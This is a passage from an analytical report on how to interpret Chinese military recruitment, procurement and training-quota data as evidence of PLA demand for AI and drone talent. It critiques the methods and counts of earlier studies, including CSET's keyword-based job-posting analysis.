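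The systems engineering institute's brochure is the most useful of the civilian ones for AI. The institute recruits for eight subordinate units, which it calls only "Unit One" to "Unit Eight", and wants people with full-time doctorates for all of them. The disciplines appear to match the units as follows.

| Unit | Accepted disciplines |
|---|---|
| One | Intelligent science, mathematics, computer science, systems science, management science, software engineering |
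| Two | Systems engineering, library and archive studies, control engineering, communications engineering, electronic science, computer science |
| Three | Communications engineering, computer science, ordnance science, aerospace science, electronic science, optical engineering |
| Four | Electronic science, computer science, communications engineering, optical engineering, cybersecurity, control engineering |
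| Five | Mechanical engineering, control engineering, oil and gas engineering, electrical engineering, materials science, electronic science |
| Six | Electronic science, textile engineering, biomedical engineering, computer science, food science, mechanical engineering |
| Seven | Mathematics, management science, biomedical engineering, control engineering, computer science, electronic science |
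| Eight | Management science, systems science, control engineering, instrument science, ordnance science |

Only Unit One lists intelligent science, the official Chinese discipline closest to AI. None of the eight units lists data science, machine vision or unmanned systems, though specialists in these fields could apply under the broader headings.

Only one of the institute's eight units names intelligent science, so a narrow definition counts one unit as looking for AI talent. All eight qualify if computer science or control engineering is enough, since six accept computer scientists and the other two, Units Five and Eight, accept control engineers. Because this broader "AI-adjacent" label covers every unit, including Unit Six, which also recruits specialists in textiles and food, it can't be used to tell the institute's units apart.

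Unit One's other disciplines are consistent with AI work, but they would also suit a group that simulates campaigns or plans supply networks, perhaps using AI as one method among several. Without a description of duties, it is hard to tell which kind of work the unit does.

The institute doesn't say how many places it has either, and it labels the list "long-term" needs. Unit One may have wanted one specialist in intelligent science or ten, or may have had no vacancy at all in the 2026 round. The list is best read as a standing description of the people the institute would like to hear from. This is also only one institute, with research in 32 disciplines, so the proportions in its brochure can't be applied to the rest of the Academy, let alone to the PLA.

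### Computing graduates at the Audit Office

Keyword searches can mislead. A search for data specialists would find the CMC Audit Office because it accepts graduates in computing, big data and software engineering, as well as accounting, finance, economics and civil engineering, but the office hires the computing graduates as auditors.

军委审计署 lists audits of military institutions, equipment, construction projects and how officials have handled money, along with upkeep of its own information systems. Some of the computing graduates might write software to flag suspicious invoices, which could well use machine learning, but the brochure lists no such work. This is the ordinary demand for office computing that any large organisation has.

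The Audit Office plans to recruit about 130 people, enough to distort a count, and does not break that figure down by subject. If only one in ten had a computing degree, those 13 recruits would exceed all 11 posts in NUDT's officer plan for 2026–2027.

The brochure also gives a reason for the hiring, which few employers do. All the recruits are to fill vacant authorised civilian posts in the office's audit bodies. The office (军委审计署) published a similar brochure a year earlier, in October 2024, with much of the same text about loyalty and fighting corruption. The two brochures are at least as likely to result from staff leaving, or from an old increase in authorised posts that the office has been slow to fill, as from new expansion.

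The figure of 130 was also provisional because it depended on higher-level approval. A brochure like this comes out before the position plan and records what the employer hopes to get. If the plan later gives a lower number, the plan is the better source.

The Audit Office's post is hard to mistake for AI work because the office's name and its description of the duties make the work clear. If an employer with vaguer descriptions advertised the same post as "technical support" and accepted the same computing degrees, an outsider could hardly tell it from a job on an AI project.

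### Units without names

Many PLA units appear in public under a five-digit cover number instead of their true designation, which could reveal their command and function. Recruiters sometimes hide even the cover number. In the 2023 round for directly selected officers, they listed many employers only as "a certain unit" of a service, followed by a serial number. One of these, Unit 49 of the Strategic Support Force, had two places in Luoyang for research on the uses of high-power microwaves and lasers. The duties are unusually specific, but the employer is almost anonymous. AI was listed first among the eight accepted disciplines, but a physicist or an optical engineer could have filled both places.

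Analysts cannot use these serial numbers to track a unit over time, because next year's table may number the units differently. A cover number usually lasts longer. Analysts search for it in procurement notices, court records, job advertisements and academic authors' affiliations, hoping to find it next to a street address or the unit's real name. They can then check the address against satellite images or other units known to be there.

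The systems engineering institute's brochure can be read in the same way. Unit Seven has a telephone number in Tianjin, where the institute confirms it has a branch, while the other seven units have numbers in Beijing. The contact's email address begins with *weiqin*, a common abbreviation for military medical support, and the unit also accepts biomedical engineers. These clues make it fairly likely that Unit Seven works on medical equipment or medical support, in which case a computer scientist there would probably do medical work.

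The case for Unit Six is weaker. Textiles and food science suggest uniforms and rations, but this guess rests entirely on the list of disciplines. An analyst who identifies the unit from this list can't then cite the list as separate evidence that a uniforms-and-rations unit wants computer scientists. The circular reasoning is obvious to someone reading the brochure, but much harder to notice once the guess is in a database and other people have copied it.

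Telephone numbers and addresses can mislead as well. In the 2023 officer round, the navy's "Unit 3" had posts in Qingdao, Laiyang and Beijing. For several of the Qingdao posts, applicants had to ring a number in Huludao, in another province, so locating the unit by its telephone code would put those engineers in the wrong city. A headquarters may have been recruiting for its outlying sites, or the navy may have put several organisations under one label.

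Two units can share a compound, so a correct address may still lead to the wrong unit. Identifications also go out of date. Any that pointed to the Strategic Support Force needed checking again after it was dissolved in April 2024. It would help if analysts gave the date and evidence for each identification and marked those that depend on a single clue.

### Jobs that never reach the plan

Some AI jobs do not appear in the civilian plan because the PLA fills them internally. Under the 2026 rules, existing civilian staff could not normally apply, so the round does not show transfers between units. For example, if a machine-learning engineer transfers from a logistics institute to a drone laboratory, the laboratory gains an AI specialist without advertising. The institute may then advertise for a replacement, and an analyst would see demand for AI at the institute but not at the laboratory.

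Officers can also convert to civilian posts in the PLA and continue doing technical work there without going through open recruitment. The guide from 中央军委政治工作部 gives bonus marks to the spouses and children of officers who have converted, so evidently enough officers do this to need a rule.

An entire AI organisation can start with staff transferred from within its parent group. China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, set up an intelligent-technology research company in April 2022. According to its recruitment notice (航天智能院, 2023), the company drew its first staff from AI specialists already working elsewhere in the group. It had this core team before it published the notice, which was for graduates finishing in 2023. If the PLA builds AI units in the same way, public vacancies will appear only after a unit has its core staff. Those vacancies may also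 be for junior posts, while the people who decide what the unit works on have been there from the beginning.

The PLA's civilian regulations also let employers recruit senior or unusually specialised people directly, outside the open competition. This probably matters most for heads of laboratories and chief engineers, whose grades are too high for the open round. A unit could appoint a well-known AI scientist directly and advertise for two programmers to assist her, and only the programmers' jobs would appear in the plan.

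Other people work in PLA laboratories without holding a PLA post. For example, candidates for the AI-testing team at 军事科学院 who don't meet the standards for joining the military can enrol as graduate students without military status, provided they meet the Academy's other conditions. Such a student might spend years testing AI for the PLA and never appear in a count of officers or civilian personnel.

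It is difficult to say how much AI work these routes account for, so absence from the civilian plan is weak evidence, especially for a new unit or a senior post. The routes are not necessarily secret or sinister, since universities and companies also transfer staff and approach senior candidates privately.

### Hiring or buying

A unit that needs an AI system can also pay a supplier to build it. The supplier then employs the engineers, so the PLA has no vacancy to advertise for that work.

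The best public evidence of how much the PLA buys comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to help sort them and extract details, then checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 of the 3,789 organisations that had submitted bids.

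The 2,857 contracts are AI-related under a broad definition, which covers anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology. That includes language models and self-driving vehicles, but also some virtual reality platforms, logistics systems and data collection tools. The number of contracts and the number of AI-labelled posts measure different things under different definitions, so comparing them can't show that the PLA buys more AI than it builds.

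Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. For comparison, the Audit Office offers a new recruit with a doctorate in Beijing about 15,000 yuan a month in take-home pay, including housing subsidies. At 2023 and 2024 exchange rates, the average contract would have covered that pay for about ten people for a year, and fewer once the employer's other costs are included. So a typical purchase might replace a year's work by a small team, though many purchases will have been mostly equipment.

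McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. The leading state-owned winners were China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (a different company from the missile maker above) and China North Industries Group Corporation. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were firms that reported no state ownership, two-thirds of them founded after 2010. Universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also won contracts. An AI researcher can therefore work on a PLA project while employed by a university or a young private firm, and no PLA recruitment notice will show it.

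Suppliers' job advertisements can be more informative than the PLA's. 航天智能院 wanted engineers to design unmanned systems, make groups of machines work together and write navigation and guidance algorithms, and researchers to study swarm intelligence, including how to train it. An NUDT advertisement would probably have described all of this work as "scientific research". Suppliers' advertisements are good evidence of what a defence company is developing, but they do not show that the PLA has ordered it.

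A unit might buy what it needs because a supplier already sells it, because buying avoids a wait of at least six months for a recruit from the open round, or because the supplier has senior engineers whom the unit could not recruit through that round. Hiring makes more sense when the work needs constant access to secret data, or when a system will need changing for years after delivery.

A unit that buys AI still needs some technical staff to write the requirements, test what arrives and keep it running. The Academy's team for testing AI may exist partly for this purpose. Vacancies are a poor guide to how ambitious a unit is. A unit that buys an advanced system might advertise only for a tester and a network engineer, and so look much less serious about AI than one that advertises for five developers to build a simpler system itself.

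Changes in procurement could also mislead anyone who tracks vacancies over time. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20% (the study gives 16%). Their value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The comparison starts in May because the data for January to April 2023 are incomplete. If AI vacancies had fallen over the same period, a shift towards suppliers would be one possible reason.

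Award notices have gaps similar to those in the vacancies. McFaul and colleagues had access only to public documents, which exclude classified contracts, and they think their figures almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. A company that does well in public bidding may later receive work by invitation or without competition, and those contracts may never become public. The most sensitive AI projects are therefore probably under-represented in both award notices and vacancies. A unit missing from both may be doing no AI work, or it may be doing work that the PLA takes particular care to hide.

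## What do quotas for non-commissioned officers and cadets show about AI and drones?

The PLA is more open about the technicians it trains than about the engineers it hires. Its published quotas for targeted-training NCOs, who study at civilian vocational colleges before they join, list the service or arm, the specialty and the number of places. School-leavers need this information to choose a course, but notices for civilian vacancies often omit some of it. The quotas do not name the unit, though, and they concern future needs, since students who started in autumn 2025 will not enter the PLA until March 2028.

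### Counting the quotas

In January 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research centre of the US Air Force, published a study by Xiaoke Qi of the 2025 targeted-training quotas. Qi compiled the quotas from provincial and college notices and counted 21,000 places at 48 colleges in 63 fields, an average of about 330 places per field. Allen had counted 32 colleges in 2022, so the programme has probably grown, although more colleges do not necessarily mean more places.

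The 2026 figures have come out province by province. Shandong has 1,886 places at 47 colleges (徐, 2026, *47所高校面向山东招定向培养军士 普通类提前批报考*), Hunan has 1,762 at 36 (舒, 2026, *全国36所地方高校拟在湘招收定向培养军士1762人*), and Jiangxi has 972 at 35 (Jiangxi's conscription office, 2026, *江西省2026年招收定向培养军士工作全面开启*). Ningxia and Heilongjiang have far fewer, with 307 places (宁夏网络广播电视台, 2026, *6月25日至7月1日报名！2026年宁夏招收定向培养军士通告发布*) and 230 places (孙, 2026, *今年定向培养军士在黑龙江计划招收230人*) respectively.

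These five provinces have 5,157 places, about a quarter of Qi's national total for the year before. An analyst can add their places together because each place is for students from one province. Adding the number of colleges in each notice would count some colleges more than once, because the same colleges recruit in several provinces. All five Hunan colleges that take students from Hunan also take students from Jiangxi, for example. The college counts in the four notices that give one add up to 134, nearly three times as many as Qi found in the whole country. Adding a college's own national total to the provincial tables would also count its places twice.

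Estimating the national total from one province would be even less reliable. Multiplying Shandong's quota by China's 31 provincial-level regions gives more than 58,000 places, but using Heilongjiang's gives about 7,000. At least four of the five totals also include recruits for the People's Armed Police, so they don't count PLA recruits alone.

None of the five totals separates drone or AI places from the rest. Heilongjiang refers applicants to the province's general admissions plan for the details, and Ningxia to a social media account. 舒 reproduces Hunan's details as images, which a keyword search would miss. Someone could probably repeat Qi's count for 2026, but would have to do much of it by hand. Until then, there is no reliable way to tell whether the drone and AI quotas rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

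Only 17 of the 5,157 places in 2026 are for women, which offers a hint about how hard the PLA finds it to recruit technicians. If it were very short of candidates for drone or computing courses, it could easily admit more women. Perhaps it has enough male applicants, or perhaps it is unwilling to change the mix of men and women in its units even where it is short of candidates.

### Drone places in the Army and Air Force

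By Qi's count, the Army offered 4,000 targeted-training places in 2025, of which 890 (22%) were in drones. The Air Force offered 3,805 places, of which 420 (11%) were in drones. The Army's drone quota alone is nearly three times the average quota for a field across all the forces.

This is the study's strongest finding because it requires very little interpretation. The equipment is clear from the specialty and the force from the quota, and the numbers are too large to be explained by spare capacity at one college. Recruits also go directly into NCO posts that match their specialty, whereas a computing graduate who applies for a civilian post may end up in unrelated work, such as auditing. The Army evidently expects to need many people who can fly, launch or repair drones from 2028 onwards.

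The likely size of that workforce depends on how long people stay, and applicants agree to serve for at least five years. If the Army repeated the quota of 890 every year, and everyone finished the course and left after exactly five years, the programme would sustain a force of 890 × 5 = 4,450 drone specialists. If they stayed for ten years, it would sustain 8,900. Both figures are upper limits for those lengths of service because, according to the Jiangxi and Heilongjiang notices, colleges do not replace students who drop out.

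The drone quota is much weaker evidence about AI. Many military drones need a person to steer them by video feed, so an army that buys more of them needs more pilots. An army whose drones can navigate and find targets by themselves might need fewer pilots for the same number of aircraft. The PLA could therefore recruit many operators while its drones have very little autonomy, and a future fall in the quota could mean the software had improved. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know which drones the recruits will use and how many each person controls.

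The quota also covers only one way of finding drone operators. Serving soldiers can train as NCOs at the PLA's own academies. The academies' 2026 admissions plan, which the CMC's Political Work Department issued with the education ministry and the CMC's training department, has about 12,000 places for soldiers and armed police on NCO courses at 29 academies. Applicants for the ordinary diploma course must choose a subject that matches or is close to their present job. An Army conscript who already flies drones could therefore become a drone NCO without appearing in Qi's figures. The Air Force's lower share may mean it needs fewer drone technicians, or only that it trains more of them internally.

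### What the diplomas prepare people to do

Provincial notices describe the training in general terms. Before recruitment starts, each college works with a teaching body chosen by the receiving force to draw up a course plan, which sets the subjects, timetable and graduation standard. According to both the Jiangxi notice and 孙's report on Heilongjiang, specialist courses must concentrate on the basic theory and basic operating skills of the intended job. Students should reach at least an intermediate vocational skill level or a junior professional title. They also take the military courses that China sets for ordinary universities, and the college can add a few for the particular force.

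Under this rule, a drone course would probably cover how the aircraft and its control link work, how to prepare and fly it, and how to find and repair faults. A graduate might replace a damaged motor, calibrate a camera or plan a route. Designing a new flight controller, the software that keeps the aircraft stable, would usually require much more mathematics and engineering than students could learn in the time available.

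A diploma in AI application is easier to misread, since "AI" in a course title suggests research. Under the same rule, the work would be closer to preparing and labelling data, installing existing models, connecting them to cameras or databases, and checking that they still work after an update. Someone with these skills may also adapt a model by training it further on local images. This is AI work, but it doesn't involve inventing a training method or building a large model from scratch.

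Students have only two and a half years at college, which supports this reading. Entry standards are also modest. 徐 reports that applicants in Shandong need at least 240 marks out of 750 in the university entrance exam. Many of those admitted will have scored higher, but the PLA does not need to set such a low minimum for people it expects to develop algorithms.

In *湖南省2026年军队院校招生政策答疑* (2026), 刘正, a Hunan conscription official, makes a similar distinction between the two streams. He explains that targeted training concentrates on specialist skills and leads to a technical NCO post, while graduates of military academies mostly go into work such as command, management or technical research and development. The vocational colleges are therefore the wrong place to start looking for the people who will develop the PLA's AI, although a few NCOs will surely write software and some academy graduates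 never will.

These technicians may still matter a good deal to whether AI works in practice. Wang and colleagues found that PLA-linked writers complain of scarce data, and a unit needs people to collect sensor recordings, label them and notice when they are wrong. Researchers at a laboratory in Changsha can build an image-recognition model, but they cannot easily tell that a camera on a ship has been sending blurred pictures for a month. An AI quota could therefore be a useful sign that a force is preparing to use the technology, even if the quota has little to do with inventing it.

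In 2026 the PLA is running a pilot in which NCOs who already have a junior-college diploma study for a vocational bachelor's degree. It has 1,333 places in 43 subjects at 23 academies. The official who described the pilot linked it to demand for NCOs in important posts in new types of combat forces, which may well include drones. The pilot is small compared with the 21,000 places in Qi's count, but growth in its technical subjects would be better evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced skills than growth in ordinary diplomas would.

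### Two claims about the new arms

Beyond the Army and Air Force figures, Qi describes the Information Support Force's recruitment in AI and drones as large-scale. The force had 520 targeted-training places in 2025. Neither AI nor drones was among its three largest specialties, the third of which had 70 places.

If AI and drones each count as a single field, these numbers mean that neither can have had more than 70 places, or 13% of the arm's total, and that together they can have had at most 140, or 27%. The Army had more than six times as many places in drones alone. The true figures for the Information Support Force could be far below these maximums, because fields outside the top three might range from 65 places down to five.

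A ranking outside the top three is not enough to support "large-scale", even as a description of proportions. The phrase might be defensible if a small arm gave a quarter of its places to AI and drones, which would be a serious commitment, but the ranking is also compatible with a token intake. It would also help to check whether drone training is spread over several of the 63 fields. If flying and maintenance were separate entries, for example, the combined total could exceed 70, and the ceiling would need recalculating.

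Qi also expects the Aerospace Force to be central to unmanned operations, but the evidence is at most 50 drone places. The Air Force has more than eight times that number and the Army nearly 18 times, so judged by drone technicians alone, the Aerospace Force would be one of the less important participants.

A space organisation might want a few dozen drone technicians for mundane reasons, such as inspecting antennas, surveying a launch site or looking for fallen rocket parts. Fifty people could do a lot of this work without the organisation having any role in unmanned combat.

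Qi's expectation could still be right for a different reason. Drones that fly far from their operators often depend on satellites for navigation and communication, and the Aerospace Force is responsible for space. A satellite technician may do more for a long-range drone than someone who repairs its propeller. But the technician's specialty would probably be communications or aerospace engineering, so the drone quota would not include them. Better evidence would be exercises in which the Aerospace Force supported other services' drones, or documents giving it that task.

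Both claims rely on a small quota to confirm a plausible guess about what an arm might do. The Army would probably not offer 890 places if it had little interest in drones, but the Aerospace Force could offer 50 under almost any view of its role, so its quota is weak evidence for any particular one.

### Recruits as a share of each force

Raw totals favour large forces, so it seems reasonable to divide the number of places by the number of people a force already has:

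recruit ratio = targeted-training places ÷ estimated personnel.

For the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles, this gives 3,795 ÷ 120,000 = 3.16%. For the Army it gives 0.41%, which implies a force of roughly 975,000. The Rocket Force's ratio is nearly eight times as high, but that alone doesn't show that it is modernising much faster or needs technical skill much more.

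The first problem is that the personnel figures are outside estimates, some of which may be several years old, while the places are for 2025. If the Rocket Force had grown to 150,000 by then, its ratio would be 2.53%. An ordinary error in the estimate can change the ratio's first digit, so there is little point in quoting the second decimal place.

Outdated personnel estimates probably cannot explain the whole gap. The Rocket Force would need about 925,000 people, nearly half of the entire PLA, to match the Army's ratio. So it very likely takes more targeted-training recruits for its size than the Army does.

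Faster turnover is one possible explanation for a higher ratio. Two forces of 100,000 people might each have 20,000 NCO posts, all filled from vocational colleges. If people stay for five years in the first force, it needs 4,000 recruits a year, a ratio of 4%. If they stay for ten years in the second, it needs 2,000, a ratio of 2%. Both forces depend equally on technical NCOs and neither is growing, so the ratios differ only because people leave the first force sooner.

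By the same arithmetic, the Rocket Force's quota does not necessarily mean the force is expanding. If recruits stay for five years on average, 3,795 a year would maintain about 19,000 posts, or 16% of the force. If they stay for ten, it would maintain about 38,000, or 32%. Either share is plausible for a force with so much complicated equipment, so one year's ratio is not enough to tell whether it is adding posts or only replacing people who leave.

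The services may also draw their NCOs from different sources. The Army has a large pool of conscripts whom it can promote or send to an NCO academy, while the Rocket Force may prefer recruits who have already studied electronics or mechanics at a civilian college. The ratio would then partly reflect whether the military or a civilian college provides the training. A fairer comparison would add each service's NCO places for serving soldiers and divide by its total number of NCOs, which the PLA does not publish.

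The problem is worse for the three new arms, because the best-known personnel estimate covers the whole of the old Strategic Support Force. Dividing the Information Support Force's 520 places by that estimate would compare one arm's recruits with the combined staff of several.

Even a perfectly accurate ratio of intake to force size would reveal little about AI. The Rocket Force's 3,795 places cover all of its specialties, and a missile brigade needs mechanics, drivers and radio operators. The Army's ratio is much lower, but more than a fifth of its places are in drones, which shows a clear interest in that field. The share of places in AI or drone specialties is therefore more useful here than the ratio.

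### What cadet quotas add

Academy cadets are more likely than non-commissioned officers to be people who might one day design military AI or decide how to use it. Under the 2025 plan, the Cyberspace Force's university had 1,277 places for cadets and the Information Support Force's had 401. The Cyberspace Force's figure, more than three times the other, is a plausible sign that the PLA wants many officers trained in cyber operations or related subjects.

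Neither figure is a count of AI students. A cyber force's university probably teaches networks, cryptography, languages and military leadership as well as machine learning. 刘正 explains that the PLA generally assigns academy graduates according to their subject and the needs of its units. A cadet from the Cyberspace Force's university might therefore spend a career in the Navy rather than in the force that trained them.

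The split between command and technical tracks matters more for cadets than for NCOs. Command cadets prepare to lead troops, while technical cadets prepare for work such as engineering. In 2023 the PLA added a third category that combines the two, according to China Brief. Two academies could each have 400 places, but one might mainly train platoon leaders and the other software engineers. An analyst should record both the track and the subject before treating a place as evidence of demand for technical talent.

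The 2026 reforms may make the tracks harder to interpret. The PLA is introducing what it calls through-training for new officers, who will first get a general scientific, military and political foundation in a bachelor's degree and then train for their first job. The degree also puts more emphasis on command skills. If future engineers and commanders spend more of their first years studying the same material, the quotas will be a weaker guide to their eventual jobs.

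Comparisons over time are also difficult because the list of academies has changed. In 2023 the Strategic Support Force had two universities that admitted school-leavers. By 2026 its three successors had one each, and the number of Army academies on the list had fallen from ten to five. A rise at one university may therefore only reflect cadets whom another academy used to train. National totals avoid this problem, and they have changed little. The PLA planned to admit about 17,500 school-leavers at 22 academies in 2026, compared with 17,000 in 2023.

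Official statements about the 2026 intake put other priorities ahead of AI. 新华网's *国防部：2026年全军院校计划招收约1.75万名普通高中毕业生* (2026) lists the defence ministry's three main points as through-training, better preparation of political officers and a new eight-year course for military doctors. Training in emerging technologies comes after these, as something the academies will continue. This could mean that the PLA already regards its technical programmes as well established. At the least, the order is a reason to doubt that AI was the main influence on the new plan.

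A commentary published with the training department's interview lists AI and unmanned equipment, alongside communications engineering and joint command, as subjects that match the demands of modern war, but gives no number of places for any of them. The 2026 plan from the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department is online as a long series of images, so a text search for "artificial intelligence" would find nothing even if the tables contain the term.

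An academy's name is a poor substitute for the list of subjects its cadets will study. NUDT is one of the PLA's main centres of AI research, but in 2026 the ministry chose it to train school-leavers as political officers, with degrees in Marxist theory and in ideological and political education. If NUDT's cadet quota grows this year, some or all of the extra places could therefore go to people who will never study machine learning, even though an analyst might reasonably read the growth as an investment in technology.

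## How are military AI vacancies counted, and how reliable are the counts?

The main published count of military AI vacancies comes from commercial job websites, not from the PLA's own position plan. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, worked with AMPLYFI, a British machine-learning company, to collect Chinese job advertisements between April and July 2021. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022) describes the whole collection, and *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) searches it for military employers. The data are more than five years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA wants now. The method is still relevant because anyone counting PLA vacancies today will face most of the same problems.

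### From 10 million advertisements to two

AMPLYFI's software downloaded 10.1 million postings from four job boards and removed 3.3 million duplicates. A language model trained on about 4,800 hand-labelled postings then sorted the rest by occupation. CSET kept Technical Team 1, which covers computing and mathematical jobs such as software developers, and Technical Team 2, which covers people such as electrical engineers who could join an AI project with little extra training. The researchers searched these postings for 28 AI keywords, then looked for employers that belonged to the PLA or to 13 defence-affiliated universities under American export restrictions.

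| Step | Postings left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Download from four job boards | 10.1 million | – |
| Remove duplicates | 6,808,298 | 67% |
| Keep technical jobs | 955,432 | 14% |
| Keep postings with an AI keyword | 58,229 | 6.1% |
| Keep defence-affiliated employers | 81 | 0.14% |
| Keep the PLA itself | 2 | 2.5% |

The share of postings counted as AI jobs depends heavily on the definition used. Gehlhaus and colleagues put 31% of all the postings in China's "AI workforce" because their definition included people who support AI products, such as compliance officers and sales engineers. Only 0.86% of the postings were technical jobs with an AI keyword.

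The last number in the table should arguably be five. CSET counted NUDT as a university, but the Central Military Commission runs it, so its vacancies are also PLA vacancies. NUDT had three postings, all for algorithm engineer or similar jobs in its electronic science college in Changsha. Some were in the college's department of intelligent sensing, and the rest were in a laboratory that studies how a complex electromagnetic environment affects electronics.

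Five is still a tiny number for an organisation that advertised 27,821 civilian places in 2021, since even 1% of those would be 278. But CSET did not search the Military Talent Network, where the PLA advertises these places. Peterson and colleagues recognised the problem and thought the PLA probably recruits most of its AI talent in other ways, such as through university job fairs and defence job boards. The count is therefore not evidence that the PLA had little interest in AI specialists in 2021.

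Even the coverage of commercial websites was narrow, with about 95% of the postings coming from one board, 51Job, partly because other sites blocked automated downloading. CSET tuned its language model to keep non-technical jobs out of the technical groups, which also excluded some technical jobs before the keyword search began. A military employer that advertised under a vague name, such as "a research institute in Nanjing", would not have matched CSET's list.

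Counts this small also vary by chance. If searches like this one found five PLA postings on average, about 12% of searches would find two or fewer. A rise from two to five in a later year would therefore be weak evidence of growth.

### The aircraft designer from Nanjing

Both postings that CSET attributed to the PLA came from the 60th Research Institute in Nanjing. The institute dates from 1952 and has more than ten laboratories, which work on drones, flight control, small jet engines, laser communications and combat simulation. The advertisements placed it under the PLA's General Staff Department, which Xi's reforms had reorganised in 2016. The institute may have reused an old description, or the postings may have been old, since some in the collection dated back to September 2016. Either way, an analyst would need to check who controlled the institute in 2021.

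One posting was for an engineer to write algorithms that locate, detect and track objects in images and video. This is computer vision, a branch of AI, so the post counts as an AI job by any reasonable definition. The other was for an aircraft structural designer to help test, evaluate and build trial versions of drones. Peterson and colleagues noted that this job had more to do with the aircraft than with AI, but it stayed in the total. Excluding it would reduce CSET's PLA count from two to one.

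The designer's posting probably matched because it contained the Chinese word for drone, 无人机. CSET's keywords included 无人 ("unmanned") and 人机 ("human-machine"). Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple search finds both strings inside 无人机, the second only by coincidence. Any advertisement that mentions a drone can therefore match two AI keywords, even if the job is wing design or office work. The problem is especially serious for this employer, the 60th Research Institute, because most of its advertisements could mention drones. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania listed one of the institute's unmanned helicopters among the aircraft in PLA service.

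Some other keywords are nearly as troublesome. "Human-machine" was the second most common in Technical Team 2, with 5,483 of the group's 22,031 postings. It also matches 人机界面, "human-machine interface", which in a factory usually means a control panel. The keyword for "autonomous", 自主性, is also an ordinary word for an employee's ability to work independently. "AI" can refer to Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program that employers often ask web designers to know.

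The count for Technical Team 1 therefore deserves more trust than the count for Technical Team 2. In Team 1, 28% of the keyword matches mentioned machine learning. In Team 2, only 2% did, while 56% mentioned robotics, which could mean training a robot to recognise objects or repairing its gearbox. Excluding Team 2 would reduce the number of defence postings from 81 to 59. This correction would be crude, but it would remove the aircraft designer from the count.

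Employers' names caused similar errors. CSET checked the employers by hand and discarded 117 postings from private companies, more than the 81 it kept. It explains that the short names of some universities overlap with common phrases. For example, 成电, short for the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also occurs in 集成电路, "integrated circuit", so a search for the university could return any chip maker with that phrase in its name.

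### Why Fujian led the map

Fujian, a province on the coast opposite Taiwan, had 24 of the 81 defence-affiliated postings, more than any other. Fifteen came from a manufacturing technology institute in Quanzhou, which the Harbin Institute of Technology had set up with the provincial government. The other nine came from an information technology academy in Putian, which the Beijing Institute of Technology had set up with the city. This suggests that Fujian's high count reflects hiring by these two institutions rather than preparations for a war over Taiwan.

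Only six of the 79 university postings came from main campuses, and those six probably include NUDT's three in Changsha. Beihang, an aerospace university in Beijing, had 30 postings, the most of any university, but all of them came from its institutes in Kunming, Nanchang, Ningbo and Hangzhou. All five of Tianjin University's postings were in Sichuan.

Peterson and colleagues suggest that local governments pay for these institutes to attract AI talent to their areas. The Putian academy's stated purpose is to train people who can make Fujian strong in AI, big data and the industrial internet. The parent university's military ties are not enough to establish whether an engineer there works on a defence project or helps a local shoe factory automate its production line.

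The institutes may also be prominent because they recruit like companies. A new institute far from its parent campus has few local students, so it needs to advertise on sites such as 51Job, while an established laboratory in Beijing or Harbin can recruit its own doctoral students. If so, the map shows which defence-affiliated employers use commercial job boards and is a poor guide to where China does its military AI research.

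The keywords are another reason for caution, because only one of the five leading provinces, Jiangxi, had a top keyword that clearly refers to machine learning ("deep learning"). The most common keyword among defence postings was "robotics" in Fujian, Sichuan and Zhejiang, and "unmanned" in Yunnan.

Counting employers instead of postings would change the ranking, because an institute that posts the same kind of job 15 times would have much less influence on it. Fujian's 24 postings came from two institutes. Zhejiang had only ten postings, but Beihang alone had two institutes recruiting there. Labour economists sometimes prefer to count employers. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), a Polish study, estimates how many employers have vacancies by combining official records with job-board advertisements.

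### What an online vacancy measures

The Polish study also explains that vacancies are only the unfilled part of the demand for labour, so a full measure has to add the people already in work. A military laboratory with 200 AI engineers and one vacancy needs far more AI talent than a new one with no engineers and five vacancies, but a count of advertisements would rank the new laboratory first.

Employers advertise some jobs without intending to fill them. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) examines these "ghost jobs". One cause is that an additional online posting costs an employer almost nothing. Ghost jobs are hard to identify from outside, because an employer who cannot find a suitable candidate may also leave an advertisement up for months. They are probably less common in the PLA's official plan, where each vacancy needs an authorised post. The joint institutes in CSET's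 data are more like ordinary employers in this respect.

Long-running advertisements distort a count even when every job is real. CSET collected whatever was on the websites at the time, and the number of postings visible on a given day depends on how long each one stays up:

visible postings = new postings per month × months each stays up.

Counting the advertisements visible on a given day gives more weight to those that stay up longer. Suppose one institute publishes ten AI advertisements a month and removes each after a month, while another publishes two a month and leaves each up for six months. On an average day, the first will have ten visible and the second 12, although the second advertises only a fifth as many jobs. Such counts therefore overrepresent hard-to-fill posts and jobs listed on neglected web pages. An analyst can reduce this bias by counting only advertisements that first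 appeared within a fixed period.

Job boards also over-represent some kinds of worker. Nearly 80% of the postings in CSET's collection asked for five years' experience or less, and Gehlhaus and colleagues suggest that employers often find senior people through personal contacts. A much larger ShanghaiTech University study of about 40 million online advertisements from January to April 2026 warns that its figures cannot be scaled up to national totals. The platforms cover white-collar jobs and large cities better than manual work and rural counties, and a bigger sample would not correct this.

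### Has anyone repeated the count?

No later study seems to have repeated the search for PLA jobs behind CSET's 2021 figures. Gehlhaus and colleagues planned a second collection to measure change from year to year, but CSET's more recent work on military AI uses purchasing documents. McFaul and colleagues studied contract awards, and *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Qi's count for the China Aerospace Studies Institute uses official recruitment quotas. These sources are closer to the PLA than a commercial job board is, but they measure purchases and training places rather than vacancies.

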